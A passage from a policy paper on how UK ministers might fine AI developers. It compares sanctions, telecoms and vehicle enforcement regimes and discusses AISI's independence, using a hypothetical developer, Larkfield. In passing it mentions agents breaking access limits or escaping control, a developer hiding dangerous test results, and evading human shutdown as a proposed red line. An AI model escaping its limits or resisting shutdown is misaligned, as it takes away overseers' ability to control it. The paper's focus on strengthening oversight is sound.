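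Huawei faced no fine either, because the order bound its customers. It lost a large part of the British market without anyone having to prove it had broken a rule. The vendor directions proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could affect an AI developer in the same way.

Checking compliance would be harder with AI than with phone masts, where an engineer can visit and see whose equipment is installed. A hospital that has to stop using Larkfield's model could switch to another in an afternoon, but it could also switch back, or buy software from a third company without knowing that it uses Larkfield's model.

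### Investment screening

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government block or unwind takeovers that threaten national security. A buyer must get approval before acquiring more than a quarter of the shares in a company in certain sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence. It is an offence to complete the deal without approval or to break a minister's order about it. Officials in the Investment Security Unit gather the evidence with help from other departments and the intelligence agencies.

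The secretary of state can fine a company up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Larkfield, with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £1 billion. The minister must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed the offence, which is the standard in a criminal trial. The company can appeal to the High Court, which can cancel or reduce the fine.

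These protections are stronger than those in the telecoms law, but they protect only the company. The high standard of proof may even help a minister who wants to be lenient, because the minister can easily say that some doubt remained.

Ministers have used the Act mainly to control deals. In November 2022, for example, they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor plant in Wales. The government's early annual reports on the Act recorded applications for retrospective approval from buyers who had completed deals without permission, but no fines.

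Leniency can be sensible when a law is new and a small company has overlooked it. The reports gave totals for these late applications but did not name the companies, so readers could not check whether the government had treated a large investor more leniently than a small one.

### Sanctions fines and the Standard Chartered review

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, enforces financial sanctions such as asset freezes and bans on lending to named companies. Its officials investigate suspected breaches and decide on the fine. They must be satisfied that a breach is more likely than not to have occurred. For breaches since 15 June 2022, they need not show that the company knew or had reason to suspect it was in breach. The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement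 and monetary penalties guidance*.

Under the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) must send a company a notice of intent and consider its reply before imposing a fine. A minister becomes involved only if the company then requests a review of the fine, and can uphold it, cancel it or substitute another amount. If the minister does not cancel the fine, the company can appeal on any ground to the Upper Tribunal, which can also cancel it or change the amount.

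The largest case shows how much difference a minister can make. Between 2015 and 2018 Standard Chartered, a British bank, made 102 loans to Denizbank, a Turkish bank then owned by Russia's state-controlled Sberbank. EU sanctions, which still applied in Britain, banned most such loans longer than 30 days. OFSI concluded that 70 of the loans broke the rules. It could fine Standard Chartered for only 21 of them, worth £97.5 million, because its power to impose penalties began in April 2017.

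In 2019, OFSI imposed two fines on Standard Chartered, of £11.9 million and £19.6 million, totalling £31.5 million. The bank asked for a review in January 2020. Six weeks later the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, who reviewed the case personally, cut the total to £20.47 million. He agreed that the bank had made the loans and that the case was in the "most serious" category. But he thought OFSI had given too little weight to the bank's good faith, its cooperation and the improvements it had made since, according to OFSI's *Report of Penalty for Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2020).

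The published figures suggest how far the minister lowered the starting point for the fine. The legal maximum was half of £97.5 million, or about £48.7 million. OFSI's fine of £31.5 million included a 30% discount because the bank had reported itself, which implies a starting point of £45 million, or 92% of the maximum. If the minister kept the discount, his reduced fine implies a starting point of £29.2 million, or almost exactly 60% of the maximum. The report gives his reasons for a lower fine but does not explain why they led to 60% rather than, say, 75%.

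The report also seems to have presented the minister's cut as the standard discount for voluntary disclosure. It gives the discount as £11,028,190.17, which is exactly the difference between OFSI's total and the minister's. A 30% discount would have been about £13.5 million from OFSI's starting point, or £8.8 million from the minister's. This was probably a clerical mistake, but someone who read only that paragraph would not realise that a minister had cut the penalty by £11 million.

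None of this shows that the minister acted improperly, since a reasonable person could give good faith more weight than OFSI did. But the Economic Secretary is also responsible for government policy on banks, so he was reviewing a fine on a company in an industry he was supposed to help. An AI minister would be in a similar position with Larkfield.

The only earlier review had an even larger effect. In 2019 a minister cut a £300,000 fine on Telia Carrier, a telecoms company, to £146,341, as the law firm Willkie noted. Anna Bradshaw, a sanctions lawyer, said the differences between OFSI and the minister suggested that "something more problematic may be at play", according to Peters and Peters' *Partner Anna Bradshaw is quoted in the Global Investigations Review* (2020). Two cases are too few to tell whether ministers were too lenient or OFSI, which was only a few years old, was setting its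 fines too high.

The 2017 Act originally required the minister to carry out the review in person, but the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* removed that requirement from 15 June 2022. A minister can still carry out the review, but can also pass it to a senior official. OFSI gives the reviewer a summary of the case and answers questions, but does not recommend an outcome.

Markom Management, which had sent about £417,000 to a person under sanctions, went through the new procedure in 2025. OFSI reduced its proposed fine from £400,000 to £300,000 after reading Markom's reply. The minister delegated the review to a senior Treasury official who had not worked on the case, and the official upheld the fine, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2025). No politician decided this fine, but one case cannot show that officials are stricter than ministers.

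Since February 2026 a company can settle with OFSI for a 20% discount if it gives up its rights to a ministerial review and a tribunal appeal (OFSI, 2026), so more cases may now end before a review. The company can comment on the public summary of its case, but OFSI refused industry requests to keep settling companies anonymous. In August the London branch of Citibank settled for £4.73 million, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026). Mondaq's *OFSI Imposes Fine Of £4.73m On Investment Bank* called it OFSI's second-largest fine and reported that the new chancellor planned to raise the maximum fine from half the value of a breach to all of it.

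There have been enough sanctions fines to see some pattern in them. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists fines on 15 companies between January 2019 and March 2026, including £390,000 for a subsidiary of Apple. Standard Chartered paid 92% of the total amount. In three more cases OFSI published details of a breach without imposing a fine. Publishing such cases would be valuable for AI too, because people could see some of the decisions not to fine.

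### Self-driving vehicles

Of these laws, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most closely related to AI. The transport secretary authorises self-driving vehicles, and each authorised vehicle must have a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle stops meeting the requirements, the transport secretary can order the company to correct the fault, make it put things right for people who suffered, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. The company can appeal to a tribunal. The Act leaves the maximum fine to regulations, so the minister who imposes the fines also proposes the limit on them.

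The transport secretary wants a British self-driving industry to succeed but must also penalise it. An AI minister would face the same conflict. The Act reduces this conflict by requiring a public statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish reports. The department's own figures could therefore show that a minister had ignored a dangerous vehicle.

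The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent others, not to establish blame or liability. This approach comes from air accident investigation. Engineers may speak more openly to someone who wants to know why a car failed to detect a cyclist than to someone preparing a fine. The inspectors are separate from the penalty decision, but they are not fully independent of the transport secretary, who appoints them.

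The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, nobody can know whether these arrangements work when a popular carmaker's car is in a serious accident.

### Connected products

Since April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of internet-connected products such as cameras, speakers and routers to meet basic security rules. They cannot sell products with an easily guessed default password, and they must tell customers how long security updates will continue.

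The Act makes the secretary of state responsible for enforcement, but the Office for Product Safety and Standards carries it out. The office is part of the business department, and its civil servants test products, investigate companies and can demand a recall. It can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a company can appeal to a tribunal. The office was not known to have fined anyone in the regime's first year.

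British law has long allowed officials to use most powers that Parliament gives to ministers. In a 1943 case about the requisition of a food factory owned by a company called Carltona, the Court of Appeal accepted this because ministers could not take every decision themselves. Under a "ministerial" penalty power, the minister may therefore choose the fine personally, or officials may decide it without the minister ever hearing of the case.

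The office has an advantage over a minister because it handles many small cases under the same rules, and its staff have little to gain from pleasing one manufacturer. But they still work for a minister who controls their budget and can ask about a case. The arrangement also puts testing and punishment in one body, which the 2024 paper argued against for AISI. An inspector can buy a camera in a shop, but an AI developer can keep an unreleased model to itself.

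### Critical third parties in finance

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the Critical Third Parties regime. Once the Treasury designates a technology supplier, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority set rules for it and oversee it together.

The Treasury was slow to start, as MPs complained in January 2026, but it designated four large cloud and technology companies in July and has since added five more, according to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL). This weakens the earlier evidence that ministers were unwilling to act against such companies. But designation is politically much easier than a fine, because it brings a company under supervision without requiring a minister to accuse it of anything.

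The regulators cannot fine a critical third party for breaking these rules. They can criticise it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial companies. The company can challenge either decision in the Upper Tribunal. The regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system, not the whole company.

Politics can still influence the list. The Treasury might leave out a supplier that had promised a large investment, and there would be no formal decision for anyone to challenge. But designations are public, so a missing company would be fairly obvious if its main competitors were on the list. Once the Treasury has designated a company, the minister has no say over any later sanction.

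### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who gathers evidence | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Route of challenge | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms supplier orders | Ofcom, if the minister directs it; NCSC advises | Secretary of state | 10% of telecoms turnover; £100,000 a day if the breach continues | No appeal in the enforcement sections; judicial review | Orders to 35 companies about Huawei; no fine announced |
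| Investment screening | Investment Security Unit | Secretary of state | £10m or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | High Court can cancel or reduce the fine | Several deals blocked; no fines in the early annual reports |
| Financial sanctions | OFSI | OFSI, then a minister or senior official if the company asks | £1m or 50% of the breach's value, whichever is greater | Upper Tribunal, on any ground, after the review | At least 16 companies fined from 2019 to August 2026 |
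| Self-driving vehicles | Transport officials; separate inspectors study incidents | Transport secretary | Left to regulations | Tribunal | Full scheme planned for 2027 |
| Connected products | Office for Product Safety and Standards | The same office, for the secretary of state | £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Tribunal | No known fine in the first year |
| Critical third parties | Financial regulators | Treasury designates; regulators enforce | No fine; public criticism or limits on services | Upper Tribunal | Nine companies designated in 2026 |

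The last column is the weakest part of the precedent. Safeguards are tested only when a minister has a reason to ignore them. If ministers have never fined anyone under a law, nobody knows whether its notice procedure would restrain a vindictive minister or whether its appeal works. Defenders of a ministerial power over AI could point out that ministers have held several similar powers without a scandal over a corrupt fine, but this is weak evidence for the safeguards if the powers were never used. Failure to use a power may even be a sign of the undue leniency that the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

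The sanctions regime provides better evidence, though still not much. If one ministerial review in three were improper, there would still be about a 30% chance that three in a row were entirely proper. So even if the reviews of Telia, Standard Chartered and Markom were all beyond criticism, they could not rule out a serious problem.

### What would carry over to AI

The telecoms law's division of work would suit AI well. Ministers would enforce their own national security orders, and a regulator would enforce ordinary duties such as incident reporting. But AI has no equivalent of Ofcom, which is partly why the 2024 paper proposed ministerial penalties.

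A small enforcement office inside a department could fill the gap for a few years. Officials at OFSI and the Office for Product Safety and Standards can already investigate companies and set fines without a minister approving each fine. The new office would not need a long search for premises or a board. It would have to be separate from AISI, to protect the institute's access to models.

The sanctions regime's ministerial review is harder to justify for AI. It gives a developer a reason to lobby a minister after officials decide to fine it, and nobody else can ask the minister to review a fine that is too small. A company that can appeal to a tribunal on any ground does not need a minister to correct mistakes. If Parliament kept the review, it could require a published explanation of any change to the fine, including the amounts before and after.

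An AI law could adopt, almost unchanged, the telecoms procedure's notice stating a proposed fine and its rule that the final fine cannot exceed that amount. It should leave out the minister's freedom to decide whether the monitoring body looks at a company. The law could instead give AISI a continuing duty to monitor every developer the rules cover, and require reasons when a case ends without a fine.

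No-blame inspectors like those in the Automated Vehicles Act would also be useful for AI, because understanding an incident may be more urgent than punishing anyone for it. If an agent escapes from Larkfield's control, AISI needs to know quickly whether other companies' agents could do the same. A separate investigator could later establish whether Larkfield had broken a rule, but AISI and the investigator would need clear terms for sharing logs and interviews.

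The sanctions formula for the maximum fine would not work. The Treasury can fine up to half the value of a forbidden loan, but if Larkfield hid the results of a dangerous-capability test, no money would have changed hands and the maximum would be £1 million, or 0.005% of its turnover. A share of turnover is more suitable, but Parliament would have to say which turnover counts. A 10% maximum would be £2 billion if the law counted Larkfield's worldwide turnover, but £30 million if it counted only sales to British customers and those were £300 million.

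These regimes are strong partly for reasons that no AI statute can copy. Telecoms companies have masts in Britain, carmakers need permission to use British roads, and shops can take unsafe cameras off their shelves. Sanctions are a partial exception, since OFSI can act against conduct abroad if the conduct has a UK connection, such as the involvement of a British company or a payment through London. A foreign developer that serves British customers over the internet would also have such a connection, but that would not make a fine easier to collect.

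## Keeping the technical evidence independent

Before anyone can collect a fine from a foreign developer, someone has to show that it broke a rule. The 2024 proposal gave that job to AISI. A government that wanted to protect a company might find it easier to stop AISI from producing the evidence than to ignore it later. Ministers could influence AISI's leadership, research, budget, choice of models to test and publications before any penalty case existed.

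### Who runs AISI and what it studies

AISI's staff are civil servants in the Cabinet Office, which gives them some protection because the Civil Service must recruit on merit, so ministers cannot just appoint allies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, once advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, so party loyalty does not seem to have decided who does the job under Labour. But the director has no statutory term of office, and no committee of MPs has to approve a dismissal. A government could also sideline an uncooperative director by reorganising the institute.

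Ministers have already changed what AISI studies. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had set up a criminal misuse team there to work with the Home Office, and had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. Five months earlier the Tony Blair Institute paper had cautioned against defining AISI's role solely in terms of national security.

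Some observers suspected Kyle of trying to please the new Trump administration, which disliked work on AI bias. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. An elected government may set such priorities, and he did so openly, in a letter he placed in the libraries of both Houses. But the change meant that AISI might have little evidence to give a minister if Parliament later made it an offence to release a model that discriminates against some users. The instruction to test every model treated companies equally, but a minister with the same authority could tell AISI to look especially hard at one of them.

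### The October 2026 Budget

AISI is well funded. The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave it £120 million as part of an AI package worth more than £600 million, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described this as additional investment. A column in Mint, *AI oversight*, put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American equivalent. At that rate, the new money would fund the institute for almost two years.

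AISI's dependence on ministers for nearly all of its funding is a concern. A government that can announce £120 million in October can cut the budget at the next spending review without having to say that an unwelcome finding was the reason. The abolition of AISI's parent department in July had already led to an urgent question in the Lords about the funding of AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

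The Tony Blair Institute suggested that industry might help pay for safety testing, as it does in many regulated sectors. A compulsory levy would make AISI less dependent on the Treasury. Voluntary contributions would be worse than none, because a company could stop paying after a bad result.

### Access by permission

AISI's access to models has been uncertain from the start. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried in 2024 by reports that it could not test some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023.

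In September 2026 the uncertainty became a diplomatic problem. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

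De Zoete told a Commons committee that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. For a time, then, AISI had tested OpenAI's most advanced model but not Anthropic's, so even a scrupulous minister might have had enough evidence to act only against OpenAI, the company that had cooperated.

The White House changed its mind in October after Narayan lobbied for access, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Asked about the future, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

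Lobbying Washington was sensible for an AI minister. But a minister who had just obtained this favour would be in an awkward position if AISI's first tests showed that an American company had broken a British rule.

### Findings that stay private

AISI publishes a good deal. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about tests AISI had published in May, which found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. But a general trend like this doesn't embarrass any particular company. AISI would find it much harder to publish evidence that a named company had misled the government, because it needs the company's consent and the minister's funding.

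The Mint column reported that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. These agreements protect unreleased models and dangerous technical details, but they would also make it risky for a researcher to reveal that ministers had suppressed a finding. A minister might be able to suppress one without forbidding publication, by asking for another round of checks, because developers replace their models every few months and a finding about an old model attracts little interest.

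AISI may also have to explain its own conduct. Narayan's statement listed AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond what their operators intended. If an agent escaped during one of AISI's tests, the developer could blame the institute's containment and AISI could blame the model. A minister could hardly fine the developer on AISI's word alone, so an outside investigator would have to decide who was responsible.

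### Proposals to give AISI a statutory basis

In its reply to a select committee, the Labour government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing that would strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In August 2026, Narayan said he might consider regulation that would require testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such regulation would change AISI's access but not its status.

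Peers tried without success to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead. Mondaq reports that Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and Oxford engineering professor, responded to events such as the Hugging Face attack by seeking three amendments linked to statutory powers for AISI. His amendment to clause 8, as listed by UK Parliament, would have required digital services that rely on an AI product to follow guidance from AISI, as well as from the Information Commission, when managing risks to their systems.

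Other peers wanted AISI to do more than give guidance. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that it should set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems and order companies to suspend any that fell short. A clause proposed by Baroness Kidron listed "red lines", such as evading human shutdown, and would have required AISI to assess and approve some AI services before anyone could offer them in the UK.

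These clauses would have made AISI more powerful without making it more independent. Under Lord Clement-Jones's version, the secretary of state would have decided by regulations which systems counted as frontier AI, and could have designated a "successor or replacement body" to AISI. A minister who disliked the institute's findings could therefore have transferred its powers to another body. Lord Tarassenko's amendment would have given legal weight to AISI's guidance while ministers still controlled the institute's staff and budget, so they might have influenced companies' duties by influencing the guidance.

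An Act designed for independence would focus more on administration than on powers. It would make AISI a separate legal body, give its director a fixed term, and limit the grounds for dismissal. It would also let AISI choose its own tests and publish the results, and set its budget for several years at a time.

### Would giving evidence end cooperation?

If AISI's results can lead to a fine, a developer's lawyers will advise it to show the institute as little as possible, regardless of who imposes the fine.

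Banks report their own sanctions breaches to OFSI, partly to earn a discount on the penalty, which suggests that cooperation can survive penalties. Developers also have a reason to cooperate with AISI, because its skilled testers may find a dangerous fault before customers do. But a bank that stays silent risks discovery through its payment records, whereas outsiders often cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. AISI's evidence has never led to a fine, so developers' reaction to one is untested.

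A legal right to test models would reduce this risk. Parliament could also bar the use of voluntary test results to prove a breach. If a voluntary test revealed a danger, AISI could still warn the government, and an investigator could then use compulsory powers to get the evidence again.

Such a rule would need careful drafting, because an investigator who already knows the result of a voluntary test knows exactly what to demand. American criminal lawyers distinguish between protecting only a person's own statement and protecting everything investigators learn by following it up. The wider protection would reassure developers more, but a company could abuse it by volunteering its worst test results early so that nobody could use them. The narrower protection seems better for AI, provided the law also treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine.

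Outside assessors could also supply the evidence. The Tony Blair Institute wanted them to do much of the routine work, while AISI mainly developed testing standards. An assessor could test Larkfield's agent to AISI's standard and report to the enforcer, which would keep AISI's researchers out of the case. However, an assessor chosen and paid by Larkfield would have a reason to be lenient, so the enforcer would need to choose the assessor and bill Larkfield.

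### The dismissal of David Nutt

Establishing an expert body in statute does not by itself stop ministers from overriding its advice. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before they change a drug's legal classification. In 2008 the council advised the government to leave cannabis in class C. Ministers moved it to class B anyway, which carries heavier maximum penalties for possession.

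The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, criticised that decision in a lecture published in October 2009. He also argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than LSD, ecstasy or cannabis. Within days the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, saying he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Five other council members resigned over the next two weeks.

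Johnson had a point, because a drug's classification depends on how much weight a society gives to personal freedom, policing and the message the law sends, as well as on the scientific question of how harmful the drug is. Nutt had spoken about both the harm and the classification. However, dismissing him also warned other advisers that their posts might depend on what they said in public. The duty to consult the council protected its right to give advice, but it didn't prevent the dismissal of its chair.

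In March 2010 the government published the *Principles of scientific advice to government*. Under these principles, advisers should be free from political interference and free to publish their research and talk to the media. Ministers should explain publicly why they have gone against scientific advice, and should normally meet the chair of the advisory committee before rejecting its advice. The government should publicly acknowledge and regularly review any non-disclosure agreement that it requires independent advisers to sign. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should have regard to the principles.

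These rules do not cover AISI, though they would help it if they did. They apply to independent advisers and advisory committees and exclude civil servants, who follow a separate code that requires them to serve the government of the day. AISI's researchers are civil servants, so they have less formal freedom to speak than independent advisers, even though their tests could lead to a fine of hundreds of millions of pounds.

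### Five advisory bodies

British governments take expert advice from many bodies, and the legal arrangements vary widely.

| Body | Legal basis | What it produces | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Human Medicines | Human Medicines Regulations 2012 | Advice on particular medicines | The licensing authority must consult it before refusing a licence on safety grounds |
| Climate Change Committee | Climate Change Act 2008 | Recommended carbon budgets and progress reports | Ministers must give reasons for setting a different budget |
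| Office for Budget Responsibility | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 | Economic and fiscal forecasts | It has a right to government information and discretion over its methods |
| National Data Guardian | Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018 | Guidance on patients' data | Health and care bodies must have regard to the guidance |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | None | Advice on data and AI | None |

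The work of the Commission on Human Medicines is the closest to a penalty case, because it advises on a single company's product. Ministers are legally the licensing authority, though an agency makes most decisions for them. A company facing refusal can argue its case to the commission, in writing or in person, before the commission gives its final advice. Commission members may not hold personal financial interests in drug companies. AISI would need a similar rule, since some of its technical staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It could require staff to give up shares in AI developers and to stay out of cases about a recent employer. Banning former employees completely would deprive it of people who know how the models work.

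The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) offers the best protection for the person in charge. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee both to appoint its chair and to dismiss one. Even so, in September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. Parliament later changed the law so that the OBR can report on major tax and spending plans even if a chancellor does not ask. AISI would need a similar right, or a minister could avoid bad news by never requesting a report. (The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can already raise an alert about a risky model on its own initiative.)

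Governments can also weaken a body by leaving its senior posts empty. After Lord Deben left the Climate Change Committee in 2023, it had only an interim chair for about two years, under Conservative and then Labour governments. The committee kept publishing critical reports during that time, but an interim chair who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid criticising ministers. An AISI statute could therefore set a deadline for filling the equivalent post.

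The Tony Blair Institute's preferred model is the National Data Guardian, which mostly gives general guidance on handling patients' data. A minister rarely loses an investment or an ally because of such guidance, so the Guardian's record is weak evidence of whether an institute could resist pressure over a finding that might cost Larkfield £400 million.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation shows how ministers can weaken a body inside government without a vote in Parliament. They set it up in 2018, never gave it the promised independence, and let its advisory board lapse in 2023. In 2024 they renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. AISI would be far more embarrassing to close, because it has much more money and an international reputation. But it has the same weak legal status, and in less than 18 months ministers gave it a new name, a narrower focus and a different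 department.

### Comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain duty, a minister must follow expert advice or publish reasons for departing from it. The Climate Change Act imposes this duty on ministers when they set carbon budgets, which are five-year caps on UK emissions, and the advice comes from the Climate Change Committee. In 2021 ministers set the sixth budget at the level the committee had recommended. They may have agreed with it anyway, so this does not show how much the duty influenced them.

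For AI penalties, the duty would need to separate facts from punishment. Suppose AISI finds that Larkfield gave the government a false figure. If the minister rejects the finding, the published reasons should identify a fault in the test or cite contrary evidence. If the minister accepts it but does not want to fine Larkfield, the reasons can include matters outside AISI's expertise, such as the company's prompt apology. AISI would never recommend a fine, so the minister would have no AISI recommendation on punishment to follow.

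This would show when a minister has chosen not to penalise a developer, which appeals by developers cannot do. A minister could still give dishonest reasons, or write only that a fine would be "disproportionate", so the Act should require an explanation detailed enough for an outsider to compare with other cases. The duty would also give a minister a stronger motive to prevent the finding. To counter this, the time limit for a decision could start automatically when AISI completes its report, with the date entered on a public register.

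### What an evidence report should contain

Suppose the law requires developers to give the government accurate safety information, and Larkfield reports that its agent breaks its access limits in no more than 1% of runs. AISI runs the agent 200 times, and the agent breaks the limits in 6 of them, a rate of 3%. Whether this shows that Larkfield gave a false figure depends on how AISI ran the test and how easily chance could explain the result, but a minister might be tempted to treat the 3% rate as proof.

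The report would first have to describe the method in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat the test, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it could use and the safety filters that were switched on. Larkfield might have measured its 1% with filters that AISI had turned off, in which case both figures could be right. AISI should also record what it will count as a breach of the limits before it starts testing. Otherwise it could adjust the definition after seeing the results.

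The report would then have to state the uncertainty. If the runs are independent, a standard 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 6.4%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, AISI would see six or more breaches in 200 runs only about 1.6% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence against Larkfield's figure. Three breaches in 100 runs would also be a rate of 3%, but a true rate of 1% would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so that result would be a poor basis for a large fine.

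The choice of tests can mislead even when every number is correct. Suppose AISI tests the agent in 20 different scenarios, with 200 runs in each, and the true breach rate is 1% in all of them. The chance that at least one scenario will produce six or more breaches by luck is about 28%. Reporting only that scenario would make an honest developer look guilty, and reporting only the mildest one could likewise hide a developer's dishonesty. The report should therefore list every test AISI ran on the disputed point, who chose the tests, and any request a minister made about them.

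AISI should send Larkfield a draft report and the logs, and allow it enough time to repeat the test. The final report would include Larkfield's reply, AISI's answer to it, and a list of changes since the draft. Readers could then see whether AISI had corrected a mistake or softened its language under pressure. Details that would help an attacker could go into a confidential annex, but Larkfield and any court or tribunal would need to see them.

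AISI need only report that this version of the agent broke its access limits in 6 of 200 runs under the stated conditions, and that this result is hard to reconcile with the rate Larkfield reported. It should not add that Larkfield was reckless or deserves a large fine. AISI is an expert on how models behave, but whether the company broke the law is a legal question, and the size of any penalty depends on matters such as the company's turnover and past conduct.

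An investigator also cannot find out what Larkfield knew by testing the model. Its engineers may have measured 3% and reported 1%, or they may have run too few tests and believed the 1% figure. The fine should be much larger in the first case. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the company's test records and internal messages, and would have to report on them separately from AISI.

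## Rules that limit the minister's choice before a penalty is imposed

Once AISI has reported on Larkfield's agent and an investigator has established what the engineers knew, the file goes to a minister who may owe the company a favour or hold a grudge against it. Rules written in advance can limit the minister's ability to act on either. British law already has such rules, and most of them can be traced to a review of regulatory penalties by the law professor Richard Macrory.

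Macrory (2006), in *Regulatory Justice*, studied 56 national regulators and 468 local authorities and found that many relied too heavily on criminal prosecution. He wanted regulators to be able to impose fines themselves, under six principles. A penalty should aim to change the offender's behaviour, remove any profit from the breach, suit the particular offender, be proportionate to the harm, repair that harm where possible, and deter future breaches. He also said that a regulator with these powers should publish its enforcement policy and its method of calculating fines, disclose whom it has punished, follow up its actions and check whether they worked, justify its choices every year to ministers and Parliament, and avoid incentives that might distort its decisions.

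Parliament adopted much of this in the *Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008*, which lets ministers give regulators the power to fine. The Act's main powers cover offences that were already in legislation when it passed, so a new AI law would have to copy the safeguards it wanted. Under the Act, a minister must be satisfied that a regulator will follow good regulatory principles before giving it the power, and can later suspend the power if the regulator repeatedly ignores its own guidance. This safeguard would be hard to copy if ministers imposed the fines themselves, because nobody would have that supervisory role.

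The other safeguards can work inside a department. For example, the Home Office's *Regulatory Triage Assessment* of civil penalties for failing to bring passengers to immigration control called for the penalties to be "commensurate with the Macrory Principles".

### From the breach to the notice

If an Act required developers to "manage the risks of their models responsibly", a minister could decide after an incident that almost any large developer was in breach, or that none was. A duty to report within 24 hours that an agent has got round its access limits leaves much less room for interpretation. Lawyers would still argue about when the 24 hours began, but the minister could not use the duty to penalise a company only for criticising the government.

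The law can also leave the company's state of mind out of the definition of a breach. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, no longer has to prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules, but it still considers knowledge and intention when judging how serious the breach was. Under that approach, Larkfield would be in breach if its report arrived late, and the reason for the delay would affect only the penalty. This makes it simpler to decide whether there was a breach, but the minister still has to judge the company's honesty when setting the amount of the penalty.

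A published enforcement policy lets outsiders compare a decision with what the government said it would do. Macrory found that only 17 of the 56 national regulators had one. The 2008 Act requires a regulator to publish guidance on when it is likely to impose a penalty, when it may not, and what will affect the amount. The regulator must consult before publishing the guidance. It must also have regard to the guidance when deciding cases, which is a weaker duty than having to follow it.

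Consultation works less well when very few companies face the penalties. OFSI's *Consultation Response* records that several respondents asked it to keep its existing discounts. OFSI's rules apply to thousands of businesses, so no single bank could expect to dictate them. If an AI law covered only six developers, each would know roughly how much a proposed discount was worth to it.

The date of the policy matters for the same reason. Regulation Tomorrow's *OFSI updates guidance on financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties* (2024) reported that OFSI would always apply the latest version of its guidance. OFSI now uses the version in force when it makes its first formal decision on a case. Most of Citibank's breaches took place in 2022, but OFSI assessed them under guidance from February 2026. Under a rule like this, an AI minister could rewrite the policy to suit an open case.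 The law should therefore require the minister to apply the policy that was in force when the breach occurred.

The next safeguard is to require a finding by AISI before any penalty is imposed. This would stop a vindictive minister from penalising a developer by falsely claiming that its model was dangerous. But it would also give AISI a veto, and a minister who wanted to protect a company could justify not acting by pointing out that AISI had not finished its tests. The requirement would be pointless for breaches such as a late report, which can be established without testing a model. Parliament could limit it to breaches that depend on how a model behaves.

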